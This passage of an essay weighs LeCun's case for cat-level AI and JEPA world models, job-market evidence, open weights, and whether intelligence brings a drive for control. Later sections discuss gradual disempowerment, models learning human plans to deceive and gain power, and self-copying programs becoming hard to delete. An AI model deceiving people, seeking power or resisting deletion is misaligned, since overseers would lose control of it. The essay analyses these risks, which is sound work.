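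Brooks considered the objection that progress sped up once evolution had produced symbols, so symbols may have been the key invention and researchers can start there. He replied that robots built on symbols performed worse than his, because their symbols did not match their sensors and motors. That was decent evidence about the robots of 1990, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence in general, because language models have since become very good with symbols without having a body. How late an ability evolved is also a poor measure of its difficulty. Mathematics may have come late because earlier animals had no use for it.

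Brooks and LeCun both want to start with animal-level intelligence, but they disagree about what to build. Brooks wrote that "the world is its own best model", so a robot should look at the world often instead of storing a description of it. He made the same argument in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). LeCun thinks an internal world model is what machines lack. Brooks's robot Allen avoided people without one, but a robot that has to choose between several routes before setting off cannot do so just by looking at the room it is in.

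### The embodied Turing test

More than thirty years later, 27 neuroscientists and AI researchers revived the idea of starting with animals. They included LeCun and Bengio, who disagree about the dangers of AI but both backed this research programme. Their paper, *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022), proposed an "embodied Turing test". The tester watches an artificial animal instead of reading typed answers, and the machine passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the living animal's. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

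The artificial animal can be a robot or a simulation. Researchers already have three-dimensional video of many species, catalogues of their typical behaviours, and detailed computer models of their muscles, tendons and paws. They can use a program to control a virtual mouse and compare its movements with those of real mice. Zador and colleagues would begin with worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates. In early tests, the artificial animal would have to move towards food and away from threats. In later tests, it would also have to combine smell with sight, return to remembered places, and weigh a reward against a risk.

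Supporters of the animal-first approach expect matching animals' perception and movement to be most of the work towards general AI, and the step from there to human level to be much smaller. Like Moravec, they argue that adaptability and the ability to generalise from a few observations already exist in some form in circuits for sensing and moving, which evolved over hundreds of millions of years, long before language. This is plausible, but chimpanzees have had those circuits for as long as humans have and cannot do algebra, so whatever makes the difference may be small in evolutionary terms and still hard to find. If the last step is small, the animal stage would also leave less time for safety testing than its supporters hope.

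Being indistinguishable from an animal is also an odd target for an engineer, because a robot beaver that built better dams than real beavers would fail the test. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, want to make the test stricter by also requiring a model's internal activity to match an animal's brain as closely as one individual's brain matches another's. That makes sense for neuroscientists who want to explain the brain, but it is an unnecessary restriction for somebody who wants a machine with a beaver's abilities.

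The Animal-AI project is closer to what such an engineer needs, because it tests separate abilities. Psychologists who compare species design controlled tasks that they can adapt to very different animals. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) turned such experiments into tasks for AI agents in a simulated world. The organisers used the test tasks in a 2020 competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, and initially kept them secret so that developers could not train specifically for them. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) presents a newer version of the software for both AI researchers and psychologists.

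### Cats, children and teenage drivers

LeCun makes his case with everyday comparisons. In his 2024 slides he says that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, any 10-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table in one go, and any house cat can plan complex actions. Machines can do none of these things. By July 2026 he was also saying that even the most advanced systems understand the physical world less well than a laboratory rat does, according to the Daily Observer's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2026). He thinks fluent language hides this weakness. In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University that systems that can manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to the university's own report, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

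The cat is an example of ability, and the driver and the 10-year-old are examples of efficient learning. The 20 hours are slightly misleading, though, because a learner driver has already spent 17 years watching things move, judging distances and guessing what other people will do. LeCun would agree, since he explains that the teenager arrives with a good world model and only has to learn to handle the car. So the fair comparison is between the machine's training and the teenager's whole life.

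LeCun attempted that comparison on his slides, using a four-year-old. These are his inputs.

| | Language model | Four-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of experience | 10 trillion tokens | 16,000 waking hours, or 57.6 million seconds |
| Rate | 2 bytes per token | 2 million optic nerve fibres at 10 bytes per second each |
| Total | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes |

The child takes in about 58 times as many bytes as the model, which LeCun rounds to 50. A person reading eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need about 170,000 years to finish the model's text, while the child's eyes take in the same number of bytes in under 300 hours.

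In July 2026, according to The Next Web, LeCun put all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes, or 400,000 years of reading, and the child's visual data at about the same, so the child no longer had a lead. The larger estimate for text explains only part of the change. With the 2024 inputs for visual data, the child would still be ahead by a factor of more than eleven. The two amounts are equal only if each nerve fibre carries about one byte per second instead of ten. Since the estimate changed this much in two years, it is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

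The bigger problem is that bytes are a poor measure of learning. By the 2024 figures, a child who looks at a bedroom wall for a minute receives more than a billion bytes but learns almost nothing. LeCun concedes that video is redundant, but says it is dense with information about how the world works. Text is also redundant, though much less so. If only one in a hundred bytes of the child's visual data were new, those new bytes would amount to about half of the 2024 language model's training data, without discounting repetition in the text.

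The comparison also leaves out what the child was born with, because it counts only bytes received since birth. Zador and colleagues stress that animals do not start as blank slates, and that evolution gives them most of the skills they need or lets them acquire those skills quickly. Blind children receive no pictures, yet they grow up understanding objects, space and other people. They learn about the physical world through touch, sound and movement.

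LeCun's own account of infancy suggests that watching is not enough. He says most six-month-olds do not yet know that every unsupported object falls. At about eight months, babies in high chairs experiment by repeatedly throwing their toys on the floor to see what happens, and by ten months they know. So the arithmetic supports the modest claim that text is a small and unusual part of what a child learns from, but not the claim that a machine would acquire common sense by watching enough video.

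### How a JEPA learns and plans

LeCun's method, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), is meant to address a problem with predicting video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next video frame. A model that tries to predict each pixel has to guess at details nobody could predict, such as leaves and blades of grass, and in LeCun's experience it produces a blur.

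Scientists avoid such problems by choosing a better description. The ideal gas law, for example, predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume and ignores the positions of its molecules. A JEPA has to learn such a description for itself. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta that LeCun co-authored, trained a JEPA on more than a million hours of internet video, plus a million still images. Training repeats the following steps.

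1. The software takes a short clip and hides parts of it.
2. An encoder (a neural network) turns the visible parts into long lists of numbers, called a representation.
3. A second encoder, whose settings are a slow-moving average of the first one's, does the same for the complete clip.
4. A predictor uses the representation of the visible parts to guess the second encoder's representation of the hidden parts.
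5. The software adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to make the guess more accurate.

In symbols, training tries to make this quantity small:

‖P(m, E(x)) − E′(y)‖₁

Here x is the clip with parts hidden, y is the complete clip, m marks where the hidden parts are, E and E′ are the two encoders, and P is the predictor. The bars mean "add up the sizes of all the differences", and the sum covers only the hidden parts.

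If the encoder produced the same numbers for every clip, the predictor would always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. One way to prevent it is to compute the targets with a separate encoder that changes slowly.

At this point the model can fill in gaps in a video, but it cannot predict what a robot's movements will cause. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Seven numbers describe the position and angle of the robot's hand and how far its gripper is open, and an action is a change in those numbers. The predictor learned to predict the representation of the next picture from the current picture and an action. The researchers did not use information about which task the robot was attempting or whether it succeeded.

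To plan, the system needs a picture of the desired result, such as a cup in its new place. It generates hundreds of random actions, predicts the outcome of each, and measures how far each predicted representation is from the representation of the goal picture. It keeps the best actions, generates new ones similar to them, and repeats this about ten times. Then the arm makes one movement of at most about 13 centimetres, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again.

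### What the robot arm could do

Assran and colleagues tried the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training videos. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations. The table gives average success rates over ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
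| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

This is an impressive result for 62 hours of robot video and no practice in either room. It also supports LeCun's view that predicting abstract representations is more practical than generating video. A planner using Nvidia's Cosmos video generator took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never picked up and placed the cup. The drawback, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, is that a JEPA's predictions are lists of numbers, which people cannot read the way they could read a predicted picture.

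The system still falls short of a cat. It needs 16 seconds to plan each movement, so the 18 movements that the researchers allowed for picking up and placing an object take almost five minutes of planning. For those tasks, people also gave the system two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, so the system did not have to work out the stages itself. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

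Longer plans are difficult because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, and the model's prediction errors build up from one step to the next. The second problem is very similar to LeCun's complaint that errors accumulate in long answers from language models. The arm limits this problem by checking the result after each movement, but that only helps with mistakes it can still undo.

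The training data also pose a problem for the argument about the four-year-old. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than sixty times as many hours of video as LeCun's child had been awake, yet the child is far better at handling cups. The model's weakness therefore cannot be due to too little visual data.

### Testing for common sense about objects

To test whether a baby understands that solid objects can't pass through walls, psychologists show the baby a possible event and an impossible one and measure which it looks at for longer. A longer look suggests surprise. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, explains how researchers adapt this test to machines. They measure how far each frame of a video differs from what a model predicted. If the model has learned some physics, the difference should be larger for the impossible video.

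*IntPhys 2* (2025) uses this method to test four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, they don't change into something else, they move along continuous paths, and they don't pass through each other. Most of the models it tested did no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while people were almost perfect. People did much worse on the original version, with error rates of 18 and 30 per cent for hidden objects and up to 47 per cent for continuous motion, according to *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023). So although a score at chance is bad on any version, part of the gap between people and machines on such tests depends on how clear the videos are.

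LeCun said in July 2026 that his company's video models can already detect when something impossible happens on screen. That may be true of newer models, or of simpler scenes than those in IntPhys 2. Published scores would help test the claim.

### How easily the models break

Zador and colleagues wrote in 2022 that programs that play video games superbly can fail when a few pixels change. JEPA models have a similar weakness, even though their abstract representations are meant to ignore such details. *Flow-JEPA* (2026) found that changes in a scene's appearance that were irrelevant to the task could make a JEPA much worse at planning, although the objects still moved in exactly the same way.

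A JEPA can also ignore details it needs for planning. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) studied scenes in which a small tool pushes objects across a mostly still background. The encoder could discard the tool and the objects, a version of collapse, and still predict well because almost everything else in the picture stayed the same. The remedy was to also train the system to identify which action had taken place between two moments, which requires keeping track of the tool. This restored planning, but did not yet work with larger encoders.

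*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reports that developers often can't spot a bad world model by its prediction errors. Across its test environments, the largest improvement in predicting the next step produced the smallest improvement in planning. Planning feeds the model's own predictions back into it many times, often in situations unlike its training data. Both prediction and planning were considerably worse where those data were sparse. That would be a problem for an animal-level machine, which would have to cope with unfamiliar situations every day.

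### Learning from what went wrong

A cat that misses a jump can learn from the miss. LeCun's preprint with Balestriero and Varaku, *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), describes a way for machines to do something similar. Records of what actually happened are not enough by themselves to show what a different action would have done. Suppose that actions A and B each produce scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, depending on hidden conditions. In one possible world, conditions that give A a score of 0.9 would also have given B 0.9, while in another they would have given B 0.1. Each event records the result of only one action, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two worlds.

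The authors escape by making a physical assumption. If the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces, then over a short time each barely alters the effect of the other. The machine can take what actually happened and add the difference between its predictions for the two actions:

estimated outcome = observed outcome + prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken

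Suppose the model predicts that a boat will travel 10 metres in whichever direction it steers. The boat steers north and ends up 10 metres north and 3 metres west, so a current must have pushed it west. If it had steered east, the formula predicts it would have ended up 7 metres east of its starting point.

In the simulated tests, this method found an action that would have reached the goal in 35 to 69 per cent of events. A planner that had the true simulator but did not know the outcome did so in 14 to 23 per cent. The method had the advantage of hindsight, so the gap overstates how much better it is. The method can also fail when a disturbance changes the strength of the action itself, as a worn motor does, or when objects suddenly make contact, as happens whenever a hand closes on a cup or a paw lands on a shelf.

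In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, Gary Marcus argues that the whole approach lacks a more basic requirement of a world model, namely explicit facts about time, space, causes, people and objects that a program can look up and reason with. He considers a JEPA just another opaque neural network. This criticism is stronger against JEPA as a route to human-level intelligence than to cat-level intelligence, because cats seem to manage without anything like a database.

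### Must machines pass through the animal stage?

Aiming for cat-level intelligence first makes the most sense if abilities form a ladder, with rats below cats and cats below people. AI has not developed in that order. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues when no robot could move like a cat. LeCun's assessment has also changed. His 2024 slides said language models are not good for mathematics, but in a later conversation with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, he named mathematics and coding as the two areas where he believes in them.

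LeCun answered in July 2026 that such successes come from a special kind of problem. Language, code and mathematics consist of symbols from a limited set, unlike the physical world. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him as saying that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for signals from video or industrial sensors. That goes too far, because when Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, the combination scored 84 per cent on one test of questions about videos. The encoder presumably did most of the visual processing, but the language model was evidently of some use.

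LeCun is right that we still lack domestic robots and cars that can drive themselves anywhere, but there has been a good deal of progress on narrower tasks. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, and robot arms can move cups in rooms they were not trained in, though slowly and with some failures.

In his answer, LeCun explains why mathematics came first, but he also concedes that a machine can have one kind of ability without the other. A machine that matches people at everything will have to learn to clear a table, but it doesn't have to learn this before the rest. Programs that are good at mathematics and code might even help engineers build a robot that can do it. Someone who wants a household robot has good reason to aim for cat-level intelligence first. But reaching cat-level intelligence is much less useful as a warning that human-level ability is close, because a machine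 could surpass people at most desk work without having a cat's physical skills.

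## Would reaching human level be beneficial?

A machine that surpassed people at desk work would be useful to its owner, and LeCun thinks it would also be good for people in general. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said the most interesting thing researchers will build is "an amplifier for human intelligence" (Panda, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). In his Harvard lecture, he had compared the likely effect to that of the printing press. The argument for this view has four premises.

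1. A shortage of intelligence limits what people can achieve.
2. Machines can supply more of it.
3. People will direct the machines.
4. The gains will be widely shared.

If the first two premises are true, the world as a whole would become richer and more knowledgeable. The conclusion that most people would be better off also requires the other two, and the most serious objections are to those two.

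### How much more intelligence would achieve

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI, which he thought might arrive as early as 2026, could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. LeCun's forecast is much more modest. He told the Delhi summit that AI could boost annual productivity by 0.6 per cent, according to Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026). If that means an extra 0.6 per cent every year, people would produce about 6 per cent more per hour after a decade. LeCun expects the larger effects to come from long-term progress in science and medicine.

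Amodei's essay also lists limits on the value of extra intelligence. Cells grow at their own pace, some questions need data that nobody has collected, and laws and habits slow the use of new inventions. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years to develop, with three years of thinking and nine of trials, manufacturing and approval. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would cut the total to nine years. To achieve Amodei's tenfold acceleration, it would also have to make the trials much shorter or fewer, or run many projects at once.

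Amodei gave an example of the same limit in a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic. He worries that capable models could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years of practical work even in the best case. So the first premise is true of problems like proving theorems, which depend almost entirely on thinking, but much less true of problems like vaccinating a country, which also requires practical work.

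The second premise will probably hold once someone has built a human-level machine. A person takes about twenty years to raise and educate, but a company can copy a trained program in minutes and run as many copies as its computers can handle. This would help people who need a doctor and can't find one, but doctors would have to compete with the copies.

### Amplifying people or replacing them

Printing presses put scribes out of work, but they could not write books, so authors were still needed and reached far more readers. A human-level machine could write the books too, so LeCun's comparison with the printing press works best for a machine that leaves an important part of the job to people.

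In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson distinguishes augmentation, in which machines let people do things they could not do before, from automation, in which machines take over what people already do. Both can raise output, but they have opposite effects on workers' bargaining power. Someone who controls an asset that a business cannot do without, such as useful knowledge, can demand a good income and a say in decisions.

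Suppose a translator's work brings an agency $100,000 a year and nobody else can do it. The agency would pay almost that much to keep her. If a machine can do the job equally well for $5,000, the agency loses only $5,000 when she leaves, and she cannot ask for more than that. If the machine instead doubles her output but still needs her judgement, the agency would lose $200,000 without her. In practice she would compete with other translators who had the same machine, so her pay might not rise much, but the agency would still need a translator.

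Brynjolfsson applies the same reasoning to politics. An employer cannot own what an employee knows, and no single brain can hold all the knowledge needed to run even a medium-sized business, so power has to be spread among many people. But once knowledge is digitised, a company can own it, copy it and collect it in one place. A fully automated economy could still share its output, but the recipients would be in a weak position if the owners changed their minds. The trap in his title is that people who have lost their power have no way to improve their situation.

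He thinks several groups have reasons to favour machines that do what people already do. Researchers like to copy human abilities because people are proof that the task is possible. Managers see labour as the largest item in the budget. American tax law also favours machines. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. He wants governments to correct these incentives without slowing the technology down.

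Brynjolfsson also argues that automation creates less value than people expect. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of free pottery but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new products, which also created new work. About 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940, and median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820.

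This is a good argument about ordinary machines, which do only part of a job. Brynjolfsson notes that a program may read mammograms better than a radiologist but cannot do the other 26 tasks in the job, such as comforting a worried patient. A human-level machine could do all of those tasks, as well as the new jobs that a growing economy creates. Brynjolfsson writes about "human-like" AI because he thinks "human-level" wrongly suggests that intelligence has a single scale. But his worry becomes more serious for a machine that matches people in every kind of task.

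Economists' standard reply is comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, there may not be enough of them to do everything, so it makes sense to use them where their lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. People could then still have work, but not necessarily at a decent wage. If an hour of machine work costs $2, few employers will pay a person more than $2 for the same result. The exceptions would be jobs in which customers want a human being, such as priest or perhaps footballer.

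### What has happened to jobs so far

Employment figures can show whether machines have begun to replace workers and which workers are affected first, but they can't establish what human-level machines would do, because existing systems are not human-level. Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues have looked for early signs of replacement.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, and compared what happened to workers of different ages.

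They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in these firms rose by about 6 per cent after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths, while it rose by 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in each category at the start, there would now be 89 in the first, which is 19 per cent fewer than the 110 in the second. Older workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had, and base pay changed little.

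The most interesting result for the Turing Trap draws on records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand it whole tasks. It did not fall in the same way where users mostly get help with their own work, and among workers over 40 this kind of use was associated with slightly faster job growth. Brynjolfsson's theory predicts this pattern, although he is not a neutral judge of it.

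Other causes could explain part of the gap, so a further comparison of the most and least exposed fifths allows for several of them. These figures come from firms with records going back to 2018. The standard error indicates how far chance alone might move each estimate.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap at ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 3.6 |
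| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Allowing for education cuts the gap roughly in half, more than either of the other two allowances does, and with all three the remainder is small enough to be chance. Something other than AI could have been hurting graduates, or AI could be doing most of its damage in graduate jobs, in which case allowing for education hides part of the effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. In a summary for general readers, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), they add that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

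David Deming, a Harvard economist, blames remote work for the fall in junior hiring. He told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT came out. His point about timing is fair, and the Stanford data also show some earlier differences between the occupations. But working from home accounts for less than three of the 18 percentage points in the table, so it can't be the main explanation for those firms.

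A second study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), found no sign of a crisis. It used the Current Population Survey, the American government's monthly survey of households, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. It focused on June, July and August, when many graduates enter the job market and their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

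The rate in summer 2026 was 7.3 per cent, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). Summer rates since 2022 had ranged from 6.3 to 7.8 per cent. The rate also did not rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. When Fairlie and Wu included graduates who wanted a job but had not looked for one recently, the rate was almost two points higher but still did not increase significantly in 2026.

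The two results are compatible. A graduate who would once have become a programmer but now manages a shop is missing from the first study's count of programmers, yet she isn't counted as unemployed in the second. Fewer openings in occupations exposed to AI may push young people into other work without leaving them unemployed. That would still be a loss for someone who wanted to be a programmer. Fairlie and Wu think 2026 may be the first year firms used AI widely enough for an effect to show, and warn that later graduates could fare worse.

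### Who stays in charge

LeCun is relaxed about working with AI assistants that are smarter than the people they work for. He told the Delhi audience that good managers hire people smarter than themselves, and that graduate students teach their professors more often than the reverse. But students need a degree and a salary and obey the same laws as their professors, and these constraints might not apply to machines. People might also lose control to machines that always followed instructions, which is a separate question from whether machines would try to take control.

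Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. As machines take over these roles, the institutions have less reason to serve people. Voting and consumer choice may continue but have less influence.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a bank lets a program approve loans because it is faster and makes fewer mistakes. A rival that insists on human approval loses customers and soon automates its approvals too. After some years, nobody at either bank understands the lending policy well enough to change it. The effects can also spread between institutions, for example when rich automated companies pay for political campaigns and the winners pass laws that favour more automation. *Gradual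 Disempowerment* quotes Critch and Russell, who in 2023 described a similar risk as a "gradual handing-over of control from humans to AI systems" under competitive pressure.

This argument extends the Turing Trap from workers to citizens. In Brynjolfsson's version, a small group of owners ends up with the power, but Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners could lose it, since they too would have to delegate decisions to keep up with competitors.

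Democracies can still act, though, because people hold nearly all the votes, jobs and property today and can pass laws while that remains true. Machines that faithfully served their users could warn them about the problem and help them organise. The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios also assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. If society decayed badly enough in the meantime, it might be unable to run the chip factories and power stations that AI relies on.

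That last objection is weaker than the first two, because institutions can neglect people and still run factories efficiently. Several oil-rich states have done something similar for decades. The argument for gradual disempowerment is plausible but rests mostly on such analogies, and the process appears to have barely begun, judging by the job figures. In practice, the argument implies that the third premise holds only if machines are obedient and people remain able to overrule them without sacrificing too much.

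### Open models and the sharing of gains

LeCun does not promise that the fourth premise will hold. According to Capacity, he said in Delhi that the distribution of the benefits depends on political choices. Brynjolfsson cites free trade as a discouraging precedent. Economists recommended it on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers, but the winners largely failed to do so once they had the power to refuse.

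LeCun's main proposal for preventing such a concentration of power is to release the weights of AI models, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run and modify the models. In *진짜 혁명은 아직 오지도 않았다* ("The real revolution hasn't even come yet"), an interview with the South Korean broadcaster SBS, he explained that he expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants. He fears that cultural diversity and democracy would suffer if two or three American companies and a few Chinese ones supplied all of these assistants.

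This argument is strong on information but weaker on income, because a translator who loses her job to a free model is no better off than one who loses it to an expensive one. Customers would pay less, and other firms could enter the market, but somebody still has to pay for the computers. Amodei made this point in August 2026, when he said that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing to train and run, and that open models only partly solve the problem (Fortune, 2026).

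Amodei and LeCun disagree more sharply about the dangers. In July 2026, dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, signed an open letter asking the American government not to restrict open models. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open models to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent company that did not sign.

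In his reply, published by Anthropic, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a "public good". He opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Instead he proposed three measures:

- Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- Crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model cheaply on the output of a better one.
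- Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

He rejects the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, particularly in biology. A company can monitor a closed model's users and cut them off, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

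In a post of 22 November, which NDTV quotes in full, LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers to get open models outlawed. He says Amodei has done this since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and that Amodei left OpenAI because he wasn't going to have control there. LeCun's comparison with the Ottoman restrictions on printing is weaker than it sounds, because a press in Aleppo printed Arabic in 1706, the sultan authorised a press for Arabic script in the capital in 1727, and historians doubt some accounts of the earlier bans.

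Amodei's published position contradicts the claim that he wants open models outlawed as a category. LeCun could make the better argument that even neutral tests may favor closed models. Suppose two models are equally good at designing viruses. The closed one might pass because its owner can block dangerous requests, while the open one fails because users can remove its safeguards. The test could then keep the most capable open models off the market, which would benefit Anthropic. This is a real drawback of Amodei's proposal, but it has no bearing on whether the viruses are dangerous. NDTV notes that the International AI Safety Report 2026, led by Bengio, found merit on both sides, since open models encourage research and competition but their safeguards are easier to remove.

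### Should researchers aim for something else?

Some critics think human level is the wrong target even if researchers can reach it. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term "AGI" makes people think they agree when they want different things. It also makes the goal look purely technical, although somebody has to decide which abilities are worth building and for whom. They would prefer researchers to pursue several specific goals and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

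The best reply is that generality is useful in itself, because nobody can list in advance everything that will go wrong in a hospital or on a building site. Brynjolfsson, who is critical of automation, concedes that specialised systems fail in unusual circumstances and that human-like intelligence excels in them. Researchers with a general goal can also set precise targets along the way. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that "we are building AGI" is a poor answer to someone who asks what a project is for.

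Brynjolfsson prefers machines that do what people cannot. He points out that it is often easier to give a machine superhuman ability in a new area than to match ordinary people at everyday tasks. Machines can already scan billions of web pages, but picking the ripest blueberry from a bush is much harder for them. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, also favour specialisation, though their preferred machine could learn to outdo people at any task.

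Specialised tools leave people with something to do and are easier to test, but they have a commercial weakness. A hospital with twenty excellent tools still needs staff to choose between them and combine the results, and a general system that did this too would be cheaper. If one company refuses to build such a system, a competitor may build it. Specialised tools are probably the better choice for society in many cases, but somebody would have to change the incentives to make companies stick to them.

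The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 with Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The prohibition would not cover human-level AI, but the statement becomes an argument against human-level AI if such machines could quickly design better ones.

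A defender of the research can reply that scientists will struggle to agree on the safety of a machine that nobody has designed. Delay would also do harm, because if Amodei's medical forecast is even partly right, some people would die of diseases that faster research could have cured. This harm is serious, but it would be smaller if specialised systems, which the statement would still allow, could do most of the medical work.

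### The welfare of the machines

The argument for benefit is only about people, but the machines might have interests too. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun says that machines built to his design would have the equivalent of emotions. A fixed part of the system, the intrinsic cost, measures something like discomfort, and another part, the critic, learns to predict it. A robot that expected to fall downstairs would predict a high cost and change its plan, much as a frightened cat backs away from a ledge.

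A machine may act afraid without feeling fear. A thermostat also responds to a state it is built to avoid, and hardly anyone worries that it suffers. But many people accept that cats can suffer, even though cats can't talk or do mathematics, so the question of whether a machine can suffer could arise before it reaches human level. LeCun hopes to find faults by trial and error in sealed-off test systems, which could mean running thousands of copies through thousands of simulated falls. If there is any chance that the falls would hurt the copies, researchers have a reason to investigate before running the tests.

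## Does intelligence bring a drive for control?

LeCun's robot would back away from a staircase because its designers gave it a penalty for falling. People who fear a machine takeover worry about drives no designer chose, especially a drive for control. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which LeCun and Zador published in Scientific American in September 2019, argues in four steps that intelligence brings no such drive.

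1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means, and the goal has to come from somewhere else.
2. In animals, the goals come from natural selection. Among the often violent primates from whom humans descend, intelligence helped individuals dominate others and have offspring, so people came to think that intelligence and dominance go together.
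3. Machines did not go through natural selection.
4. Intelligent machines will therefore have no drive to survive or dominate unless somebody builds one in.

Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence, like horns, helps an animal survive but doesn't make it want to dominate others. They point out that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is associated more with testosterone than with intelligence.

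The elephants are good evidence for the first step. Males and females are presumably about equally intelligent, so something other than intelligence must explain why only the males fight for dominance. Zador and LeCun add that people who seek power are rarely the smartest, but they give no data for this.

The last step is weaker. Natural selection gave animals a drive to survive, but that doesn't show that nothing else could produce one. Language models, for instance, could acquire it from the writing of people, who did evolve. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, are sceptical of many claims about scheming machines, but they accept that the training data contain plenty of human plans to deceive others and gain power, and that models could copy and generalise these plans. LeCun could answer that this is one more reason to stop building on language models,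 but his argument would still depend on how a machine learns, and he and Zador presented it as applying to machines in general.

Machines could go through something like natural selection. According to Quillette (2026), the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels think that AI systems capable of evolving might pose risks long before they reach human level. If programs could copy themselves with small changes, the ones hardest to delete would tend to become more common, even if none was very clever.

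### Control as an end and as a means

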